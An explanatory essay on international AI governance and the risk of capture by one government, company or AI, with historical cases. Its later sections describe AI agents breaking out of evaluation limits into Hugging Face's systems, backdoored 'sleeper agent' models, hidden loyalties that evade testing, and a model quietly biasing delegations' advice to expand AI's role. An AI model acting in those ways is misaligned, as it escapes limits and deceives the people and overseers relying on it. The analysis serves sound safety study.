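# International AI governance and the risk of control by a single government, company or AI system

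## What international bodies can do, and which ones exist for AI

International AI governance consists of the agreements, forums and organisations through which states try to manage artificial intelligence together. So far most of it has dealt with civilian AI in general. The risk of control by a single government, company or AI system arises mainly with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A small number of companies build these models, mostly in the United States and China. Many governments, researchers and AI companies want an international body, meaning an organisation or standing forum that several states set up with its own decision-making rules, to regulate frontier systems, inspect them or build them jointly. A body strong enough to restrain the leading AI developers could also give whoever directs it power over other countries. Much of the debate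 about international AI governance concerns how serious that danger is and whether any design can contain it.

The number of leaders who raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly's annual gathering rose from three in 2017 to 135 in 2026, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

### Where a body gets its authority

An international body has only the authority that states give it, usually through a treaty. A treaty is a written agreement that governments negotiate, sign and then ratify, which means confirming it through the procedure their constitutions require. It can create legally binding duties. Leaders at a summit more often issue a declaration, which records what they intend and which no court will enforce. An existing organisation can also create a new body under powers its members gave it earlier, which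 is how the UN's two AI bodies were created.

AI diplomacy has mostly produced declarations. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces them from the 2019 principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, through the 2023 Bletchley Declaration to the 2025 Paris summit declaration, which the United States declined to sign. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation, also produced an AI treaty in 2024. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, the legal scholar Chesterman (2026) calls the international response as a whole "overwhelmingly non-binding".

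A founding text has to settle the body's purpose, who pays, who does the daily work and how members decide. Large contributors can pressure the organisation by withholding money. Under the United Nations Charter, the General Assembly, in which every member state sits, divides the organisation's expenses among the members. A state loses its Assembly vote only when its arrears reach two full years of contributions, so a large contributor can withhold a great deal before facing any penalty. A secretariat of permanent staff does the daily work, collecting the data and writing the drafts. Delegates rotate every few years and often have little information beyond what the staff give them, so influence over a secretariat can matter more than a seat in the meeting.

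### Five levels of power

Supranational control is the power to make decisions about many countries' internal affairs that those countries cannot in practice refuse or reverse. Hardly any existing body has close to that much power. The powers that states give international bodies range from advice, through standards, inspection and sanctions, to ownership of the technology itself, and each is harder for a country to refuse than the one before.

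Governments can refuse an international body's advice more easily than its other measures. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses research for governments but does not tell them what to do. The 2023 literature review *International AI Institutions* gives the IPCC's motto as "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive". A government that dislikes an IPCC report can ignore it, with some embarrassment.

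Standards are harder to escape. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, writes technical specifications for telephone and data networks. Most are voluntary, but equipment that does not follow them will not connect to other manufacturers' equipment. Standards become even harder to escape when governments make them a condition of trade. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued for such a condition at an AI safety summit in Barbados in November 2026. He said companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they can sell in a market. A country with no AI industry would then be subject to rules it may never have voted for.

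International bodies can send inspectors into a country. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, inspects nuclear sites to check that material stays where governments say it is. A state can still shut inspectors out, though everyone will notice. Business Standard's *Russia, China veto US proposal to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* reports that since Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors have been unable to verify what happened to a stockpile of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Inspectors also learn sensitive information. If an AI inspectorate needed access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, it would be handling something that, unlike uranium, anyone with enough computing power could copy and run.

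The UN Security Council is the body that can impose sanctions, or penalties for disobedience, worldwide. Its fifteen members vote, and all UN members have agreed in the UN Charter to carry out their decisions. If the Council finds a threat to the peace or an act of aggression, it can order states to cut economic relations and communications with a country, and it can authorise military force if those measures prove inadequate. A country can therefore be bound by an order that it opposed and had no part in making.

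Ownership works differently, because an owner can have power without giving orders. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, runs accelerators that its member states fund jointly. This does not make CERN a threat, because no country's economy depends on access to the accelerators. But economies could depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all economically useful work that people can do. A body that owned the only AGI system could set terms for every country by deciding whom to supply, even if it had no legal power over them.

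The order is a rule of thumb. A standard required in every market can constrain behaviour more than a sanction that nobody monitors, and real bodies combine levels. The IAEA, for example, both issues safety standards and carries out inspections. The 2023 review instead sorted its material by function into seven models, including emergency response and benefit sharing, and counted 49 proposals for new AI institutions. It predates both of the UN's AI bodies, but one of its cautions still applies: people who model a new institution on one founded decades ago often underestimate how reluctant states have since become to create new ones.

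### What the decision rules let a strong member do

How much a powerful state gains from any of these levels depends on how the body makes decisions. Under consensus, a proposal passes if no member formally objects. Every member has the same formal power to block, but a small state that blocks alone comes under heavy pressure to give way, while a large one can hold out until the text suits it. The resulting text is usually vague. Consensus is also weak evidence of support. The General Assembly created the UN's AI bodies by consensus in August 2025, but CSIS recounts that a month later the American representative told the Security Council that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

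Formally, each state has one vote in the General Assembly and important questions need a two-thirds majority, so a powerful state can lose badly. When the Assembly came to appoint its scientific panel on AI, the United States objected and demanded a recorded vote. It lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining it and two states abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The defeat had little effect on the United States, because the Assembly can only make recommendations on matters outside its own budget and internal affairs. An outvoted power can carry on as before, and it can also withhold its money and its companies' data.

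Weighted voting gives stronger members more votes. At the International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial trouble, a member's votes depend mainly on the size of its financial commitment. The United States holds about a sixth of the votes, so it can block the largest decisions alone, because they need 85 per cent. In an AI body, the balance of power would depend heavily on what the votes were weighted by. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that, according to the UN's scientific panel, the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. If a body distributed votes in those proportions, the United States could by itself pass any measure that needed a two-thirds majority, even if China opposed it.

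A veto lets one member block a decision however the others vote. In the Security Council, any decision that isn't procedural needs nine votes in favour and none against from the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). On 17 September 2026 the Council voted on an American proposal to keep a panel of experts monitoring UN sanctions on Iran. Eleven members voted for it and two abstained, but Russia and China vetoed it. The sanctions remain in force, but without independent monitoring. According to Business Standard, the American delegate accused the two countries of hiding their own dealings with Iran, and the Russian ambassador replied that the sanctions had been reimposed illegally. In March 2024 a Russian veto ended the monitoring of sanctions on North Korea in the same way.

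Three features of this veto matter for AI. First, a permanent member can block measures against itself, because the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force. Second, both leading AI countries are permanent members. Third, a veto cannot get a measure adopted, but it can keep an existing one in force, because ending sanctions that have no expiry date takes a new decision, which any of the five permanent members can block. Amending the Charter also requires ratification by all five. A measure that one of them favours can therefore stay in force after it has lost majority support. This is a modest example of lock-in, where an arrangement becomes impossible or very hard to undo.

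### Capture, and who might end up in control

Capture happens when the staff, the experts or a majority of the members of a body that formally serves all its members begin to serve the interests of one member, one company or one AI system. This can happen without any change to the body's founding text.

Capture and supranational control can occur separately. If someone captured an advisory panel, it would produce slanted reports, which governments could discard. The Security Council can come close to controlling a small country when its members agree, even if nobody has captured it. In the worst case, both occur, and a body whose decisions countries cannot escape serves one of the parties it was supposed to restrain. Concerns about capture arise even for advisory bodies. Ukraine abstained in the vote on the scientific panel, and its delegate expressed reservations about Russia's nominee,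 saying that he had close links to Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank.

A state is the most familiar candidate for control. It has votes, money and armed force, and it can give legal orders to the companies on its territory. A company has no vote in these bodies, but it may hold the models, chips and expertise they need. allAfrica reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said in November 2026 that power was moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons". In Chesterman's more balanced account, a few private firms decide what to build and when to release it, while states keep formidable powers over markets, infrastructure and the firms themselves. Executives already sit beside heads of government in some forums, such as the ITU's AI for Good Global Commission, which first met in July 2026. Its roughly 44 members include the leaders of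 Rwanda and Singapore and senior figures from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic.

The third candidate, an AI system, needs a stricter test. If a government uses an AI system to dominate an international body, the government is in control. The system itself would be in control only if people could no longer direct or stop it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines loss of control in similar terms. The panel examined an incident in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It found that the agents had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. People stopped the agents, and the panel did not predict a severe loss of control. The incident is evidence that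 agents can break out of the limits set for them, but it involved no international institution.

### What exists in December 2026

That panel is one of two UN bodies devoted to AI, and both are advisory. Their founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), excludes military AI from their work. The panel has 40 members, whom the Secretary-General proposes and the Assembly appoints. They serve in a personal capacity for three years, and the present terms run to February 2029. Each year the panel assesses existing research in one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report, with shorter briefs on particular themes. The resolution does not give it the power to test models or demand documents from companies.

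Several clauses guard the panel against capture. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, UN staff may not serve, and members must disclose conflicts of interest throughout their terms. The funding clause is looser. The Assembly gave the panel no new budget and told the UN to support it from existing resources, but also invited voluntary contributions from states, foundations and private companies, provided the contributions are public. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments want assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report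 in July 2026. They declined to recommend policies and, Tanner and colleagues report, argued that doing so would politicise the panel's evidence.

The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a yearly meeting of at most two days. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the next will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion of AI before. The outcome was the two chairs' summary, UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, which places no obligation on anyone. It lists four areas of "emerging convergence", such as protecting children and the need to spread computing power and skills more widely. The chairs of the New York meeting have a somewhat larger task, since they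 must consult governments on common understandings about which areas of AI governance deserve priority.

Guterres has tried to go further before he leaves office at the end of December. In Barbados on 23 November, he asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight", as quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He also wants independent evaluation of advanced models, which would move the UN from advice towards inspection. But the call that he and his hosts issued at the close of the event asks states only to begin discussions on the framework. It also urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Berliner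 Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* notes that the call is a political appeal without firm funding, and reports no sign of commitments from Washington or Beijing. China and the United States are also gathering their own partners, China through a World AI Cooperation Organization, whose founding agreement 29 countries have signed, and the United States through a supply-chain group called Pax Silica.

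The UN's own powers over AI are therefore unlikely to change soon. The Assembly may reconsider the mandates of the panel and the Dialogue at its session beginning in September 2027. Oweke told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, that recent events were unlikely to change anything material at the UN before then, though members may propose new resolutions at any time. Chesterman doubts that ordinary diplomacy will be enough. He notes that the League of Nations and the UN each followed a world war and that the IAEA followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but he allows that the 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer came about without a comparable disaster.

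If the Security Council found that an AI system or programme threatened international peace, it would not need a new treaty to act. Its existing powers over trade and communications look broad enough to cover chips and data links, and the scientific panel has suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. However, the United States or China could veto any such action.

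## How a government or company could use an international body to control other countries

A government or company can control other countries through an international body only if it influences the body's decisions and those countries cannot refuse them. It can gain influence by writing the rules, paying members or staff, controlling the information that inspectors see or collect, or setting technical standards that fit one supplier. Conditional access to technology, emergency powers and possession of the data centres make decisions hard to refuse. Governments have tried most of these methods in bodies unrelated to AI.

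### Writing the rules

The states that draft a founding treaty decide who can join, what majority a decision needs, who appoints the director and when each duty begins. A government with a lead in AI could insist that other countries open their data centres to inspectors before it opens its own. The Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, would have let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. A company cannot sign a treaty, but its engineers may supply the technical definitions, and it could propose licensing conditions that only a firm of its size can afford. Treaties are public, so outsiders can look for such clauses by checking whether a different rule would change who wins a vote.

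The dismissal of José Bustani in 2002 shows how much can depend on a voting rule. Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors check that countries comply with the treaty banning these weapons. In March 2002 the United States asked the OPCW's Executive Council to call for his resignation. Seventeen members voted in favour, five against and 18 abstained, according to the International Labour Organization Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232*. The motion failed because it needed two-thirds of all 41 Council members, or 28 votes. The United States then called a special meeting of all member states, which dismissed Bustani on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. At this meeting the motion needed only two-thirds of the states attending and voting, and abstentions did not count (Brugger,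 2002, *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative*).

A third of the OPCW's 145 members were enough to remove its head. The March motion would have passed with 77 per cent under the special meeting's rule, while the April motion would have needed 97 votes under the Council's rule, about twice as many as it got. Nothing suggests that anyone wrote these rules with such a dispute in mind. But the United States could choose between two forums, and the treaty had no rule on whether or how members could dismiss a director.

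Both the United States and Bustani had a case. The American delegation accused him of an "abdication of transparency, of responsibility, and of judgement", in a statement published by the OPCW (2002). The organisation was carrying out only 55 per cent of its planned inspections that year, which the United States blamed on his mismanagement and he blamed on underfunding. Bustani said that the United States wanted "somebody more obedient". The Christian Science Monitor's *US diplomatic might irks nations* notes that he had tried to bring Iraq into the treaty while the United States was in open conflict with Iraq over weapons inspections.

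In July 2003 the Tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful, reasoning that officials become vulnerable to political pressure if member states can dismiss them at will. It awarded Bustani his lost pay and 50,000 euros. It did not rule on his claim that the Conference had misused its authority under American pressure, so the judgment does not establish why he was dismissed. The judgment also came too late to protect the OPCW's independence, because the OPCW had replaced Bustani within months and he had not asked for his job back.

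### Paying for votes and staff

Money may have influenced the Bustani vote as well. The United States paid 22 per cent of the OPCW's budget, and an OPCW official told Brugger that Washington had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed. The Sun Journal reported that this raised fears of the organisation's collapse, and that 15 of the 113 states represented at the meeting could not vote because they were far behind with their own dues. The prospect of the United States not paying seems to have increased its influence, even though other states had lost their votes for falling behind.

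The best statistical evidence on payments to members comes from the UN Security Council. Its ten temporary members serve two-year terms and cannot serve two in a row, so researchers can compare a country's aid before, during and after its term. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, made this comparison for developing countries from 1946 to 2001. After allowing for worldwide and regional trends, they found that American aid to a country rose by an average of 59 per cent while it served.

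The increase was much larger in years when the Council was busy, which Kuziemko and Werker judged by how many New York Times articles mentioned it. In the quietest third of years, members received essentially no extra American aid. In the busiest third, their aid rose by nearly 170 per cent, or by about 110 per cent in a smaller sample that also allowed for national income. A typical member received about $16 million a year in extra aid on average, and $45 million in a busy year. Aid was no higher than usual in the year before a country's election to the Council, and it fell back after the term ended. Growing awareness of a country's needs does not easily explain this pattern, because that awareness should have outlasted the term. Countries also could not arrange for a crisis to happen while they were members.

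Some of the money may have come through an international organisation. Aid from UNICEF, the UN children's agency, rose by 63 per cent for Council members in busy years, while four other UN aid programmes showed no statistically clear effect. Every head of UNICEF since 1947 had been American. Kuziemko and Werker warn that donors can earmark their contributions, so the United States may have been directing its own money rather than other countries'.

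They could not show that the aid changed any votes, because nobody can observe how a country would have voted without it, and sponsors rarely put a resolution to the vote when they expect to lose. *Buying Votes and International Organizations* goes further by using voting records from 1960 to 2015. It argues that a major power pays openly when its own public likes the recipient, and pays through an international organisation, here the International Monetary Fund, when its public is more sceptical.

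Paying countries for their votes does not always work. Yemen refused to support the use of force against Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War, and the United States cut its aid. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American diplomats reportedly promised "rich rewards" to temporary members of the Security Council. The members still withheld their approval and the resolution authorising the war never came to a vote, but the United States invaded anyway.

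A government or company could buy votes in an AI body with cheap computing power or early access to models. Neither would necessarily appear in the aid statistics that Kuziemko and Werker used, so these payments would be harder to detect unless members had to publish their AI supply contracts. African countries, which hold more than a quarter of the votes in the UN General Assembly, would be obvious targets. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, studied 35 speeches and statements by African governments and the African Union, together with their AI strategies. In both, they found that AI was discussed mainly as a means of development, with little attention to the concentration of power or dependence on foreign technology. They did not study vote-buying, but governments with these priorities would have reason to accept computing power or access to models in return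 for their votes.

Governments can also pay for an international body's staff. A body that is short of money or expertise often borrows specialists from governments, which may keep paying them and will probably employ them again afterwards. This saves the body money, but the specialists then work for both the body and their own government.

### Controlling what inspectors see and collect

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which searched Iraq for banned weapons in the 1990s, relied on borrowed specialists. Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post that American intelligence services took advantage of this. UNSCOM monitored Iraqi sites with cameras, eventually at more than 300 places. Inspectors at first drove out to collect the tapes, but from March 1996 radio relays sent the pictures to Baghdad. The American technicians who built and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives,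 and they hid antennas in them that could pick up Iraqi military communications. These communications were valuable to American military planners but mostly unrelated to banned weapons.

According to Gellman's sources, American officials considered the risk of discrediting arms inspections and decided to take it because they thought discovery was unlikely. They did not tell UNSCOM's Swedish chairman, Rolf Ekeus, or his Australian successor, Richard Butler. The CIA did tell the chairmen's American deputy, so that headquarters staff would not get in the way.

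The evidence for the hidden antennas comes from unnamed officials and classified documents. Ekeus doubted the story because Iraqi technicians regularly took the relays apart and should have noticed anything odd. A second eavesdropping operation, which targeted the Iraqi units hiding weapons from inspectors, is better established. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reported that American and UN officials confirmed it. UNSCOM's leaders knew about that operation. *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* (CBS News) reported that when the antenna story appeared, a White House spokesman acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but would not say whether it had hidden this from UNSCOM.

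The public learned about the antennas only when American officials talked to a journalist; no UN safeguard had exposed them. Some of UNSCOM's technical staff had noticed unexplained radio bursts when American spy planes flew over, but could not trace them. An Iranian agent in Baghdad had also noticed the transmissions and reported them to Tehran. British intelligence intercepted that report and asked the Americans for an explanation, apparently without getting one. By the time the story became public, Iraq had shut out the inspectors, after American and British air strikes in December 1998. The revelations helped those who wanted to abolish UNSCOM.

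According to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, a UN review panel recommended in March 1999 that the commission use UN employees instead of experts on loan wherever possible. This advice would be hard for an AI inspectorate to follow, because many of the people best able to examine a frontier model work for the companies that build them. An inspector on loan from one company could learn a rival's methods, or overlook a problem at their own company. Warning signs would include equipment that only the supplier's staff may open, and inspectors who report to their own governments first, as American team leaders did in 1991 until Ekeus found out and stopped them.

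A member can also misuse a body by feeding it information. Interpol, which connects the police forces of 196 countries, circulates "red notices", in which one country asks the others to find and arrest someone. Davies explains in *Interpol Red Notices and transnational repression* that a red notice is not an arrest warrant and that no country has to act on it. Some countries still detain people because of a notice alone. The Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering, also has great influence without legal power.

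*Interpol meets in Hong Kong as regimes weaponize its powerful 'notices'* (Tatlow, 2026) describes the case of Idris Hasan, a Uyghur who had left China in 2012. Moroccan police detained him at Casablanca airport in July 2021 because of a red notice China had requested. Interpol withdrew the notice the following month, but Hasan still spent 43 months in jail.

In January 2026 the BBC and the French outlet Disclose published findings from thousands of leaked Interpol documents. Holod's *Россию обвинили в использовании Интерпола для преследования критиков Кремля* (2026) reports that about 700 people wanted by Russia complained to Interpol's review commission over ten years, and at least 400 succeeded. Russia attracted three times as many complaints as second-placed Turkey. Interpol introduced extra checks on Russian requests after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, yet 90 per cent of Russian requests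 passed the first stage in 2024. Disclose's *Interpol Files* (2026) reports that Interpol has since relaxed some of the checks.

JURIST's *Leaked Interpol files reveal states abuse red notices to target dissidents* puts the number of active notices at 86,000, and Interpol's review commission removed at least 322 as unjustified in 2024. That is less than half of one per cent, but it does not give the rate of abuse, because Interpol has published fewer than a tenth of the notices and many people never learn that they are the subject of one. Since 2018 Interpol has also not disclosed which countries' requests it overturns most often, according to Večernji list's *Tisuće dosjea razotkrilo šokantnu istinu, cure detalji*. Publishing those numbers would be the simplest way to reveal this kind of misuse.

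Interpol has also refused requests, including a Russian attempt to pursue judges and the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, which had issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin's arrest. It says that it reviews every request and that police regularly catch serious criminals through its notices. But Holod describes a direct message in which Russian officials told police in Abu Dhabi that Interpol had refused a notice, and asked for help in finding the man anyway. EJIL: Talk!'s *The Channel INTERPOL Has Chosen Not to Watch* (2026) reports that rule changes in 2024 and 2025 restricted Interpol's oversight of such direct messages, the largest channel it operates. Members of an international body can therefore weaken its safeguards long after the founding treaty.

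An international AI body might circulate alerts about dangerous models, or lists of users whom AI providers should cut off. A government could then report a rival's model or a dissident's account as a threat. If providers' software acted on alerts automatically, it would harm the target before anyone reviewed the evidence.

### Technical standards that fit one supplier

A company can gain from a standard that describes what it already sells. Its competitors then have to redesign their products or pay for its patents, and countries that adopt the standard may have only one supplier that meets it. The company's government also gains if it can tell that supplier what to do.

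In December 2019 the Financial Times reported, based on leaked documents, that the Chinese companies ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among those proposing standards for facial recognition and other surveillance technology at the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Developing countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt ITU standards as national policy because they lack the resources to write their own. Chinese companies were already selling surveillance equipment in many of these countries.

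This is weaker evidence of capture than the Bustani or UNSCOM cases. Standards bodies are meant to consider drafts written by companies, and companies from many countries write them. Showing capture would require evidence that the ITU adopted the drafts over informed objections and that buyers then had less choice. When the Chinese company Huawei proposed "New IP", a redesign of the internet's basic protocols, Western governments and internet engineers objected, and the ITU did not adopt it.

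An AI standard could exclude competitors less visibly, by requiring safety tests that only one company's software can run or monitoring features that only one manufacturer builds into its chips. Warning signs would be a drafting group made up mainly of one supplier's employees, undisclosed patents, and a standard that nobody else has managed to implement independently.

### Conditional access

Under conditional access, a supplier provides technology only to countries that accept certain rules. The supplier may be a government that controls exports, a company that sells access to its models, or the international body itself. Each country agrees separately, so the supplier does not need to win a vote. A country that already depends on the technology may accept terms it would have rejected at the start.

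An American law once made India's supply of nuclear fuel depend on accepting wider inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In 1963 the United States agreed to supply enriched uranium for India's Tarapur power station for 30 years. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and in 1978 Congress barred nuclear exports to countries that did not open all their nuclear facilities to international inspection. India refused, the United States stopped deliveries, and France took over the supply in 1982.

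Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons was a widely shared aim, so India's case was not simply one of a single country seeking control. But it shows that conditions on access are much weaker when there is another supplier. If every country able to supply frontier AI belonged to the same body and applied the same conditions, a country in India's position would have no other supplier. Signs of abuse would include conditions unrelated to safety, different terms for countries that pose similar risks, and new demands made after a country depends on the system.

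### Emergency powers

International bodies usually act slowly, but a crisis can justify faster procedures. A government could use those procedures to impose measures that other countries would never accept in ordinary negotiations, particularly if it also holds the intelligence used to claim there is an emergency.

On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1373, which the United States had drafted. The resolution required every country to make financing terrorism a crime and to freeze terrorists' assets. Countries would normally have taken on such duties through a treaty, which each could decline to ratify. The resolution has no end date and is still in force.

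The Council also expanded an existing sanctions list of people linked to the Taliban and al-Qaeda. Governments could propose names using secret evidence, and the people named had no hearing. Every Council member had to agree to remove a name, so a single government could keep someone on the list. In October 2001 the Council listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, and the European Union froze his assets. The EU's highest court ruled in 2008 that the freeze had violated his rights because he had been unable to answer the evidence against him. In 2009 the Council appointed an ombudsperson to review such cases, and in 2012 it removed Kadi from the list.

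The resistance came from a court outside the body because the Council had no court where Kadi could appeal. An AI emergency could leave even less time for review. A government might tell an international body that a rival's model was about to escape human control, and ask it to shut down the rival's data centres within hours. Members should be suspicious if the government refuses to share its evidence, if its own companies are exempt, or if the measure has no end date.

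### Physical possession of the data centres

An AI system runs on chips in a building in some country. That country's government can send in police or soldiers, cut off the electricity or give legal orders to the staff, whatever the treaty says. A company that operates the building for an international body has some of the same power, since it controls the machines day to day.

SWIFT, a cooperative owned by banks, carries payment messages between banks worldwide. It is based in Belgium but kept copies of these messages at a data centre in Virginia. After September 2001, the US Treasury used legal orders to obtain records from that centre, including records of transfers between banks outside the United States. The programme stayed secret until the New York Times revealed it in June 2006. SWIFT opened another data centre in Switzerland in 2009, so that messages between European countries no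 longer had to be stored in the United States. The American authorities then needed an agreement with the EU to obtain European data.

In this case, possession gave the host information. The host of an AI system could also take the system itself. Other members would notice if the host seized it, but they might not notice if the host copied the model weights. Clues would include unexplained use of electricity or computing time, or the host's refusal to admit other members' staff.

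*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of chip production across democratic countries. If an international body gave each site a complete model and enough chips to run it at full scale, every host could take over the system. If the body instead divided the chips so that no single site could run the model at full scale, a host that seized its own site would gain much less, although it could still disrupt everyone else's work.

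### How common is capture?

These cases cannot show how often governments capture international bodies. Researchers and journalists study disputes, and few people write about inspections that went as planned, so capture may look more common than it is. But the most successful captures may never come to light, which would make it look rarer. The Interpol files emerged through a whistleblower, and the UNSCOM story through officials who talked to a reporter. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

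Kuziemko and Werker's study is an exception because it covers developing countries on the Council whether or not anyone had accused them of selling votes. Extra aid appeared mainly when the Council mattered, which suggests that attempts at influence depend on the stakes. An AI body might therefore work fairly for years while its decisions were minor, then come under serious pressure once it could restrain a leading developer.

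The cases also fall well short of one country governing others through an international body. The United States removed an official and gathered intelligence, and Russia harassed exiles.

### What AI adds

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power. The paper is about states and AI companies, not international bodies. It considers AI systems that outperform the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and cyberattack. They think leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt such a coup.

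Nobody can seize or hold a country alone. A would-be dictator needs soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom may refuse, resign or warn others. AI could remove this obstacle by doing their work. If an army relied on autonomous weapons and a government on AI administrators, the person who controlled those systems would need far fewer people to cooperate.

Replacing an international body's staff with AI would remove only some of the human checks on it. Staff are one check. UNSCOM's director of operations clashed repeatedly with the American engineer who designed the relays, because the engineer disclosed so little about his work. If AI agents installed the equipment, analysed the findings and drafted the reports, there might be nobody to object or to talk to a journalist. But most international bodies have no army or police and rely on national officials to carry out their decisions.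 Even if an AI secretariat obeyed the director's every order, the director would still depend on customs officers, courts and soldiers in dozens of countries. That protection would weaken if those countries automated their own enforcement, or if the body could switch off chips remotely.

The paper's second concern is hidden loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve its users or the law but secretly advances the interests of a particular person or organisation. Someone with access to the training process could teach a model to behave normally during tests and to act for that person or organisation only when there is a good opportunity. Because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, a model with a hidden loyalty could pass it on to later models.

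Experiments have demonstrated parts of this. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. The trigger was much simpler than a loyalty that waits for a political opportunity, so the experiment does not show that anyone can already build a reliable agent for a coup.

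Inspectors may be able to find an AI model's hidden aims if they have enough access. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, gave four teams a model with a concealed aim. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data found the aim. The fourth could only ask the model questions, and failed. A company that let an international body query its model but not examine the weights and training data would therefore be withholding the access that the successful teams had.

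The risk of hidden loyalty applies to international bodies more directly than the risk of staff being replaced does. If a body used one company's model to analyse inspection data from every member, a hidden loyalty could lead the model to overlook violations by the company's home country and exaggerate those of rival countries. This would resemble the UNSCOM relay problem but be harder to detect, because a technician can take apart a relay and find an antenna, but cannot find a loyalty in a model's weights in the same way. Running the same data through models from competing countries would help, provided that the models did not share an origin or training data.

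Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also warn that a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful AI. The leaders of one project might use millions of copies of a system to plan, persuade and attack while everyone else had weaker tools. Whether an international body would pose the same risk depends on what it does. An inspectorate that owns no advanced AI would not give its director this advantage, although the companies it inspects might outmatch it. A body that runs the world's only leading system would pose the full risk, because whoever controlled access to that system could use it against the body's members.

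The last step of a coup, seizing power, is the least applicable to an international body. A successful coup in a country gives its leaders a territory, an army, a tax system and often recognition from abroad, none of which come with control of an international secretariat. Members can stop paying, ignore decisions or leave, unless they depend on something the body controls. A more plausible sequence would begin with a coup, or a decisive lead in AI, in one powerful country. Its leaders could then use the body to obtain inspection data, deny chips to their rivals and present their own demands as international rules.

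## How an AI system could gain power through international institutions

An AI system has no territory, army or vote, so it could take control of an institution only if people gave it more and more to do. For example, many delegations could rely on the same model for advice and drafting, an international body could hand monitoring or enforcement to an AI that its members cannot check, or rival powers could build one AI together to uphold a treaty. None of this has happened. These arrangements are most dangerous if the AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers did not intend, and is skilled enough to pursue them for months without anyone stopping it. AI could also gain power more slowly as institutions stop needing people, even if it is not misaligned.

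### Many delegations relying on one model

International negotiations produce more documents than most delegations can read. A small country may have only a handful of diplomats to cover dozens of committees, so it could benefit a lot from a model that summarises drafts, predicts what other countries will accept and proposes wording. Larger countries would use one to save time. Since only a few companies build frontier models, many delegations would probably use the same one.

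Suppose that delegations negotiating a treaty all take advice from the same AI model, and that it slightly favours wording that gives AI systems a larger role. Unlike a hidden loyalty, this bias need not benefit any person or company. Delegates who compared the advice they received would find it similar, and might take that as a sign that it was sound, although it all came from one source. A treaty might then tell the secretariat to use AI for its reports. Later agreements would build on those reports, and delegations would keep fewer people able to do the work unaided. The AI would gain influence without anyone voting to put it in charge, and delegates who wanted to reverse this would still be relying on the same model for advice.

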